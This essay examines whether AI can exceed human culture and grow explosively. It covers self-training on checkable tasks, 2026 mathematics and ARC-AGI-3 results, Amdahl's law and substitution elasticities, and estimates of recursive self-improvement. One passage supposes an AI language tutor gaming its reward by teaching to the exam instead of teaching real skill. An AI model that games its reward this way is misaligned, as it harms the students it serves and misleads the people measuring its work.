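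On this view, such a technology passes on and reorganizes what people have discovered, but discovery requires the ability to observe a changing world, revise beliefs and set new goals. People have these abilities, but Farrell and colleagues think that current models lack them and that making the models larger won't help. They also expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in new ones. Shalizi (2025), one of the four, calls the models "a new form of information retrieval". He and Farrell repeated the argument in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

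Farrell and colleagues don't claim that this limit is permanent. They accept that an artificial system could in principle find things out for itself, since brains do. They also suggest that a model might notice connections between fields that no individual could see. A model could therefore help people go beyond what any of them knew, even as a cultural technology.

Silver and Sutton agree with much of this. They think imitating people probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important areas, because new theorems and inventions aren't in the existing data. They add that human approval can limit a learner as much as human examples do. If an expert scores a system's cake recipes by reading them, the system can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates, but it can if people bake the cakes and report how they taste. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of score a "grounded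 reward" because it measures what actually happened.

Silver and Sutton imagine a model that had learned only from the thinking of 5,000 years ago. It might have attributed physical events to spirits, and would have kept doing so until it could test its ideas against the world. Farrell and colleagues conclude that large models are not agents, but Silver and Sutton propose to turn them into agents that act and learn from the results over months or years.

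### How a model can improve on its examples

This already happens on a smaller scale with tasks that a computer can check. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like the correct ones.

Suppose there are two ways to solve a certain type of problem. In the human examples, 95 percent of people use a method that works 20 percent of the time, and 5 percent use one that works 80 percent of the time. A perfect imitator would solve 23 percent of the problems. Now let the model make a large number of attempts, discard the failures, and learn to imitate only its own successes. Repeating this several times gives the following results:

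| | Attempts that use the better method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | 5% | 23% |
| After one round | 17% | 30% |
| After two rounds | 46% | 47% |
| After three rounds | 77% | 66% |
| After four rounds | 93% | 76% |

Each round multiplies the odds of using the better method by four, because that method succeeds four times as often. The model ends up performing much better than the average person in its examples, though nobody specified which method was better.

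But if no one had ever used the better method and the model never tried it, its share would have stayed at zero. Researchers disagree about how far real models get past this obstacle. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but when each had hundreds, the original models solved at least as many. This suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia then trained a model for longer and reported that it solved some problems the original never solved, however many attempts it had.

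New methods can come from combining old steps. If a proof has ten steps and there are 20 plausible choices for each, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences, and people have written down hardly any of them. A proof checker can verify one that works even if nobody has seen it before. Silver and Sutton cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more using a proof checker. It performed well enough to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

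Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which didn't depend on human games, AlphaProof depended on human proofs to help it choose which steps to try. But it produced its later proofs itself, so it could go beyond the human culture it started from.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good field for testing this further, because a theorem follows from what mathematicians already accept, so proving it takes thought but no new measurements. A computer can also check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

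By July 2026, OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks from the 1970s. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to a post on the Computational Complexity blog, reprinted by bubbles.town, OpenAI had fully formalized its results in Lean.

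On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes a pattern in a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Leading mathematicians had long failed to prove it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but had found a new partial result by extending the ideas of human mathematicians.

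Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, but experts still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem and has no hidden assumptions. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers have built up over years, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

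unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports further checks by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a more general hypothesis for one family of related functions, but not for all of them.

People can formally check a proof without understanding it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understood the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The length of the code is a poor guide to how hard the proof will be to explain, because formal proofs can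 be far longer than human ones. The ratio of the two lengths is called the "de Bruijn factor" (Computational Complexity, 2026).

It is harder to tell how much of the achievement was Claude's. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Unlike the proof's correctness, this account of who did what depends on his word, and he works for Anthropic, which was listing its shares on the stock market that week. International Business Times also mentions a separate claim of a human proof from the same day. If that one is correct too, people were closer to a solution than the long history of failure suggests.

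Still, information retrieval can't explain a proof that nobody had written. Farrell and colleagues could answer that a person guided the work and that the model combined ideas from the mathematical literature, which is the kind of help they hoped for. If they're right, their view doesn't set a low limit on what models can contribute. The result also challenges Chollet's claim that the environment, not the brain, is the bottleneck, because every number theorist could read the same literature. Mathlib and other tools had improved, but the largest change in 2026 was probably in the model itself.

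These successes don't mean that models can solve every problem whose solution a computer can check. We can learn little about a model's failure rate from announcements of famous results, since companies seldom announce the problems their models couldn't solve.

### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a test of whether machines can do more than repeat what they have learned. Each puzzle in the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In February 2024 Chollet described language models as "a big curve fit to a very large dataset", useful for familiar tasks but not for new ones. Scores on the test supported him at the time, having gone from 0 percent in 2020 to 5 percent in 2024.

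In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the test's cost limit, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a surprising and important advance and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. He suspected the model searched through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by what it had learned from text.

He denied that o3 had reached human-level general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He described the test as the simplest he could devise for fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In his view, a system that fails has almost none of this ability and one that passes has some, but we can learn "rather little" from the score about how much.

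ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, is harder. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, the best AI model scored 0.50 percent when the test was released. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, or "harness", which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With another harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9 percent.

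Astra's higher score depended on both the harness and the model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness, but when OpenAI tried much the same settings on GPT-5.6 Sol in July, they only tripled a low score. The large difference between Astra's two scores is good evidence for the dependence claim, because the same model did much better when it could remember its own reasoning. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent is the fairer measure of how much the models improved.

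Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. It worked out the rules of each game and invented a shorthand to track what was happening. It was learning from its own experience, in games whose solutions it couldn't look up. Prior practice might still have helped, since some ARC games are public and a company can train its models on similar ones. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence requires an adjustment for such practice, which the score doesn't include.

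Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organizers' caution that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it scored 100 percent, but we can't compare that score with the others unless we know which harness produced it.

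### Are people already close to the optimum?

Chollet reportedly now thinks that human intelligence is already close to optimal. This would be a new kind of claim about a limit on intelligence, because it concerns the efficiency of learning rather than the environment. It also goes further than his 2019 paper, in which he saw no reason in advance to treat human efficiency as the upper bound.

Efficiency must have some limit. If any of 1,000 rules is equally likely to be the correct one in a game, and each experiment gives a yes or a no, even a perfect player needs about ten experiments on average to find it, so someone who needs 12 has little room to improve. People may be close to the optimum in simple games like this, but that doesn't show they are close to it in physics or medicine, where nobody knows how much a perfect learner could infer from the existing data.

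A limit on how efficiently a system learns does not limit how skilled it can become. AlphaGo Zero learned very inefficiently by human standards, needing millions of games, but it surpassed human players because it could play those games in three days. A machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could still greatly surpass people if it had far more experience and forgot none of it.

### When checking takes a laboratory or a person

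Experience is much harder to get in some fields than in others. Suppose a system needed five million trials to master a branch of biology, and each trial was a month-long experiment. Even with 1,000 laboratories working at once, it would need over 400 years. A system that began with what biologists already know would presumably need far fewer trials, but, as Kelly argued against "thinkism", it would still need some.

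Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurements a system could learn from, such as crop yields, heart rates, exam results and the strength of materials. But many of these take a long time to obtain, and most have several causes. If a health assistant recommends more sleep and the user's resting heart rate falls, the user may also have changed jobs or stopped drinking coffee. A system that learns from a simulator gets faster answers but also learns the simulator's mistakes.

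Physical skills are another weak point, as one might expect of models that learned about movement mainly from descriptions of it. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test in which nine leading models controlled a simulated humanoid robot, with five practice runs per task. All nine steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack.

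The software around the models may also have limited their performance. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, GPT-6 or a later Astra model had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, and in all 10 with improved software, taking about a quarter of the time. As with the ARC harness, improving the software around an unchanged model raised its performance. Chollet's description of the environment as the bottleneck seems at least partly right in this field.

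### Who builds the training environments?

People also created the conditions for all of these successes. DeepMind engineers programmed the Go simulator and the search, volunteers wrote Mathlib, game designers made the ARC puzzles, and Alpöge chose the approach that led to his proof. Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the matter, says that learning from experience will require a lot of new infrastructure. Someone who shares Chollet's view could conclude that a machine that learns "from scratch" is still a product of human culture.

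That is true, but it supports only the dependence claim. A Go board doesn't contain a strategy for winning, and a proof checker can reject a bad proof without having a good one. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. An ordinary computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for it to recover them from the product. People can therefore set problems they can't solve, and a machine that solves one has gone beyond the people who built its environment.

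The objection is stronger where people can't recognize a good answer. Silver and Sutton suggest that an AI language tutor could learn from its students' exam results, but it might learn to prepare students for the exam without teaching them to hold a conversation. They propose letting users correct the reward as the system learns. This brings back human judgement and some of the limit they wanted to remove. A machine in such a field could know more than its users, but it would improve reliably only in ways that somebody could notice or measure.

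A learner also needs harder tasks as it improves. In Go the tasks get harder automatically, because the opponent improves at the same rate. Mathematics has a large supply of open problems. In most other fields, people have to keep designing new tasks and ways to score them, unless machines can learn to do that.

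## Does dependence on the environment make intelligence grow slowly?

If people have to keep designing tasks and tests for machines, the machines can improve only as fast as people produce those tasks and tests. Chollet expects delays like this throughout the growth of intelligence. In the 2017 essay, he points out that many systems already feed their own growth. Robots build better robots, empires use their armies to acquire more armies, and investors earn returns on their returns, yet none of this has led to explosive growth. In the AI Podcast clip *François Chollet*, he says that people can "absolutely accelerate any problem-solving process", but that some other part of the system then becomes the bottleneck.

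Chollet's main example is science. In 2012, his essay *The Singularity is not coming* called the idea of exponential scientific progress "extremely dubious" and said that every field he knew was advancing at a roughly linear rate. Five years later he added that physics had advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, and that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. One reason he gives is that coordination gets harder as a field grows. Students train for longer, and researchers specialize more narrowly and find it harder to share what they know. The number of pairs who might need to talk to each other also grows faster than the number of people, from 45 pairs among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred.

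In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience before it can solve a new kind of problem. But he argues that getting it could take three days or three decades, and that Chollet gives no reason to expect decades. Savings accounts and nuclear bombs both contain feedback loops, but these run at very different speeds, so the fact that feedback loops are common doesn't show that intelligence must grow slowly. Yudkowsky also thinks much of the difficulty of coordination comes from human brains, which hold little information and exchange it slowly through speech.

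### How much can one slow step hold back?

In the 1960s the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps less than people expect. Suppose a share $p$ of the job runs $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole job, if that share runs 1,000 times faster | Whole job, if that share takes no time at all |
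|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 5.0 | 5 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 98% | 48 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 1,000 |

If machines did 90 percent of the work of research a thousand times faster, research as a whole would be only 9.9 times faster, because almost all the remaining time would be spent on the 10 percent that hadn't changed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the same figure to argue that a few components that are hard to speed up could stop a self-improving program from getting much faster.

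A tenfold gain would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Chollet expects progress to continue at roughly its present pace, which would require much larger bottlenecks. Research would stay below 1.5 times its present speed, however fast the machines became, only if at least two-thirds of the time it takes now went to steps that can't be sped up.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who still experiment on ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might speed up 50 times. By Amdahl's law, this would require thinking to take up about 98 percent of research time at present. He also guesses that processors a thousand times faster would speed up today's research by at most a factor of 5. If the true figure is near 5, computing must take up about 80 percent of the time. The two shares then add up to more than 100 percent, so the guesses are compatible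 only if researchers change how they work. Yudkowsky does expect his fast thinkers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.

The share of work that is hard to speed up can also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better AI on research: a laboratory gets more AI work from each chip, and fewer tasks remain that only humans can do. In Amdahl's terms, the first raises $s$ and the second raises $p$. If the human share of the work fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, the maximum speedup would rise from 10-fold to 100-fold. The model leaves out limits from experiments, which might persist even if no task required humans.

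### Can thinking replace experiments?

A researcher with plenty of time to think might need fewer experiments, because she can choose better ones. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If thinking $T$ and experiments $E$ have equal weights, the output of research is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}T^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

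The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is close to 0, the formula approaches the rule of Chollet's factory, where the scarcer input sets the output. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the formula gives Amdahl's law for a job that is half thinking and half experiments. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $\sqrt{TE}$, so the inputs multiply. The next table starts with one unit of each input and increases only the thinking.

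| Thinking multiplied by | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.9 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
| No limit | 2 | 512 | No limit | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking can at most double output. At 1 or above, output has no ceiling, and just below 1 the ceiling may be so high that it hardly matters. Yudkowsky's two guesses are consistent with each other at an elasticity of 1 if thinking counts for a little over twice as much as computing.

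In the first row, a laboratory that doubled its thinking would gain 33 to 46 percent, depending on which of the four assumptions holds. The question is hard to settle because no laboratory can measure its progress well enough to tell the assumptions apart. They give very different results only for increases that nobody has yet tried.

Experiments in AI research mostly require computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024, 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to final training runs and the other 90 percent went to experiments. If thinking can't replace those experiments, a company that expanded to a million AI researchers without adding chips would soon have most of the researchers waiting to run experiments.

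Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers by fitting two versions of the CES function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The basic version gave an elasticity above 1, which means the two are substitutes. The second version, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, gave an elasticity below 1, which means they are complements.

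The disagreement depends on what counts as one unit of experiment. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive and laboratories spend a larger share of their budgets on it. They seem to be substituting the cheaper input for other inputs. But if an experiment is informative only when it uses a model close in size to the best ones, and the best models have become ten times as large, each useful experiment costs five times as much as before. In that case, the larger share means that laboratories are paying more for something they can't do without.

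Both versions describe the same companies, so more data of the same kind may not decide between them. Researchers would have to find out whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates inconclusive. They suggest giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either. Judging by the table, neither method would reveal much if staff or computing were only doubled.

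### Is scientific progress linear?

Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science has advanced at a steady pace in recent times, though he blames human bureaucracies for it. Chollet adds that this pace took exponentially growing effort, with the number of researchers doubling roughly every 15 to 20 years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, measured research productivity, the rate of growth that a given amount of research produces. It found that in the United States, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

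Thorstad gives further examples. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. Rich countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but the growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent.

These findings support Chollet's claim about diminishing returns, but they count against his claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck, at least outside AI. Industries kept up their pace largely by rapidly hiring more researchers, so their steady progress isn't evidence that extra thinking makes no difference.

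Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed for each doubling grew 18-fold, so each doubling made the next about 14 percent harder. Better chips didn't produce more chip engineers, so companies had to find the extra people elsewhere. But if machines did all the research, software that ran twice as efficiently would let a company run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Doubling the workforce would easily outweigh a 14 percent increase in difficulty.

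AI software seems to have a narrower margin. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that each doubling of research effort brings between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency would then make the next 44 to 78 percent harder. Fully automated research would still accelerate if nothing else ran short, but Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle whether anything would. The estimates also come from limited data on three subfields.

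Whether progress looks linear also depends on the unit of measurement. The number of transistors on the best chips rose exponentially, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds rise exponentially. Physics has no such scale, and Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries depends on his judgement of which discoveries were important.

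Chollet writes that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant multiple in each period. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky says that a glance at world GDP refutes this. Angus Maddison estimates that world GDP, adjusted for inflation, was about $2 trillion in 1900, $5.3 trillion in 1950 and $37 trillion in 2000. Linear growth would have added about the same amount in each half of the century, but the second half added roughly nine times as much as the first. Yudkowsky attributes this growth to people deliberately looking for ways round bottlenecks and often finding them, which he says is why the world didn't run out of wheat in 1200.

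However, output is a poor measure of intelligence, and part of the increase came from population growth. Output per person still almost tripled between 1950 and 2000. The figures refute linear growth, which supports Yudkowsky, but exponential growth of a few percent a year is still slow compared with an intelligence explosion.

### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad emphasizes this difference. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. People who predict an explosion usually expect faster growth than this, and their prediction requires it to continue while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence.

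He warns against assuming that a curve rising now will keep rising. A 1960 model fitted past growth in the world's population well, but it predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and forecasters expect it to level off later this century. Physical limits can also make progress in machines level off. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

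Thorstad also finds the existing arguments for an explosion unconvincing. Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As support, he compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than Turing without inventing any computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that machines had been doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort, but Thorstad replies that the 18-fold increase in semiconductor research shows the effort wasn't constant.

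His fishing analogy is less convincing. He says the easiest fish in a pond get caught first whoever is fishing, so replacing the fishermen with machines won't help. But he accepts that ideas become harder to find partly because each scientist has more to learn before reaching the frontier, and that part of the problem does depend on who is doing the research. And if the number of fishermen doubles every few months, the shrinking stock of fish doesn't by itself determine the size of the catch.

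Thorstad also argues against growth that would carry machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, which is more growth than it would take to prove Chollet's forecast wrong. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence and that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond what we know. Someone could accept all his arguments and still expect several decades' worth of progress in the next ten years.

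### Is AI research accelerating itself?

By 2026 economists had enough data to attempt a measurement. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They follow one loop. Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

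$$r \times u \times c > 1.$$

Here $r$ is how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, $u$ is how much one extra point of capability adds to research effort, and $c$ is how many points of capability better algorithms bring. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many tests. They take $r$ to be 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. From Epoch's data they estimate $c$ at about 6.5, so an algorithm twice as efficient adds about 4.5 points. $u$ would then have to be at least 0.15, meaning that each point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

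Their rough calculation puts the actual figure at 9 percent per point, even with a generous estimate of how much AI helps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI may not have helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms increases research effort by only about half, and the effect weakens with each cycle of the loop.

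This calculation could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people judging their own work and covers only the part of research that engineers do. But 9 percent is an average, and they think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One of the estimates they list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold in their formula to 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent average.

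Other evidence also suggests that nothing dramatic had happened yet. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold speed-up that it could attribute to AI. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives about 14 points a year since September 2024. As far as this index can show, AI progress therefore sped up and then stayed at about the same speed. That is much faster than Chollet's forecast would suggest.

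Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why such a curve can't settle the question. He compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research becomes harder, and calls the ratio a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. An improvement leads to larger ones if the number is above 1, and its effects die away if the number is below 1. Money and chips can make progress fast even when the number is below 1, and progress can look ordinary for a while after it rises above 1.

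His model also limits the speed of an explosion. An improvement can help with the next model only after a laboratory has built and tested the model that contains it. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each new model takes six months, a gain can grow by at most about half every six months, however much research the laboratory does in between. Burtsev adds that laboratories learn from one another. Suppose an improvement in either of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 in that laboratory and 0.4 in the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

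An acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of an AI system than others. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double that use. Progress would then come in spurts, each ending when the easy parts were finished. Some better algorithms also work only in very large models, so a laboratory might need more chips before it could benefit from its own discoveries.

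The acceleration might be narrow, too. AI could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, which a computer can test, and still lack the judgement to decide which problems matter. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves or their own work. Nearly all of these systems improve against a fixed test that someone else supplied. They improve most where the test is strict, such as a proof checker, and least where they rely only on their own evaluations. Their need for tests supplied by others is the same dependence on people that limits learning from experience in general.

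AI researchers disagree about how much these obstacles matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

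Most interviewees at leading AI companies saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would need new breakthroughs. The company researchers had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed, but their employers also profit from high expectations. Some academics said colleagues would think them cranks if they raised the subject. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, so the interviews can't be treated as a poll. They also took place before the advances of 2026.

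*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the gains from automation have not reached the level an explosion would need but are probably approaching it. That is a reasonable reading of these numbers, but they are too uncertain to predict whether or when AI research will reach that level.

### Outside software

Software is unusually easy to improve because a program can test thousands of versions of itself at once and delete the failures. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes why this is harder for a robot. Every attempt takes time on a real machine, and someone may have to put the objects back afterwards. Grippers wear out and sensors drift, so the robot changes slightly as it practises. Restoring an old version of the software doesn't undo physical damage, such as a broken cup. A sensor may also record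 a failed grasp as a success, which leads the robot to keep practising the mistake.

Luo and colleagues found robots that had improved their behaviour, and some that had improved the way they learned, but no study that could attribute a gain to recursion, where each improvement helps to produce the next. Hardly anyone has run the necessary experiment, so recursion may still be possible for robots. But without evidence of it in robots, we can learn little from self-improving code about how quickly machines could transform factories or laboratories.

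Even people who expect a great deal from AI accept limits of this kind. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *Machines of Loving Grace* about what millions of brilliant AI systems could achieve. He named five things that would hold them back:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, so experiments take time.
- Some questions lack data, and thinking can't supply it.
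- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need for people's consent slow things down.
- The laws of physics rule some things out.

Amodei still predicted that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if at most a tenth of the present work stays as slow as it is now. This seems ambitious when a clinical trial may have to follow patients for years. He expected intelligence to find ways around some of the limits over time, such as better measurements that show sooner whether a drug works. His company sells AI, so he has an interest in high expectations, but his list of limits is much the same as a sceptic's. He and Chollet disagree about how much time the slow steps take, and neither has measured it.

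Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought the slow steps would set the overall pace. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguished between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Electric motors took about 40 years to transform factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they rearranged the building around many small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread over decades too, most slowly in areas such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous. They noted that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted at most a few percent of working hours.

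More recent evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years, and on average the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three. But for most of the previous three years, AI could not carry out long tasks by itself, and executives may be no better at forecasting than anyone else.

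Slow adoption limits AI's effects on the world more than it limits AI's capabilities. A laboratory can train a better model before any hospital has bought the previous one. But slow adoption can still hold back development, because sales of one model can pay for the chips and data used to make the next. Investors currently supply most of what the laboratories spend, so slow adoption would do the most harm if investors became unwilling to keep waiting for returns. Public opposition can also limit computing capacity directly. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after local resistance.
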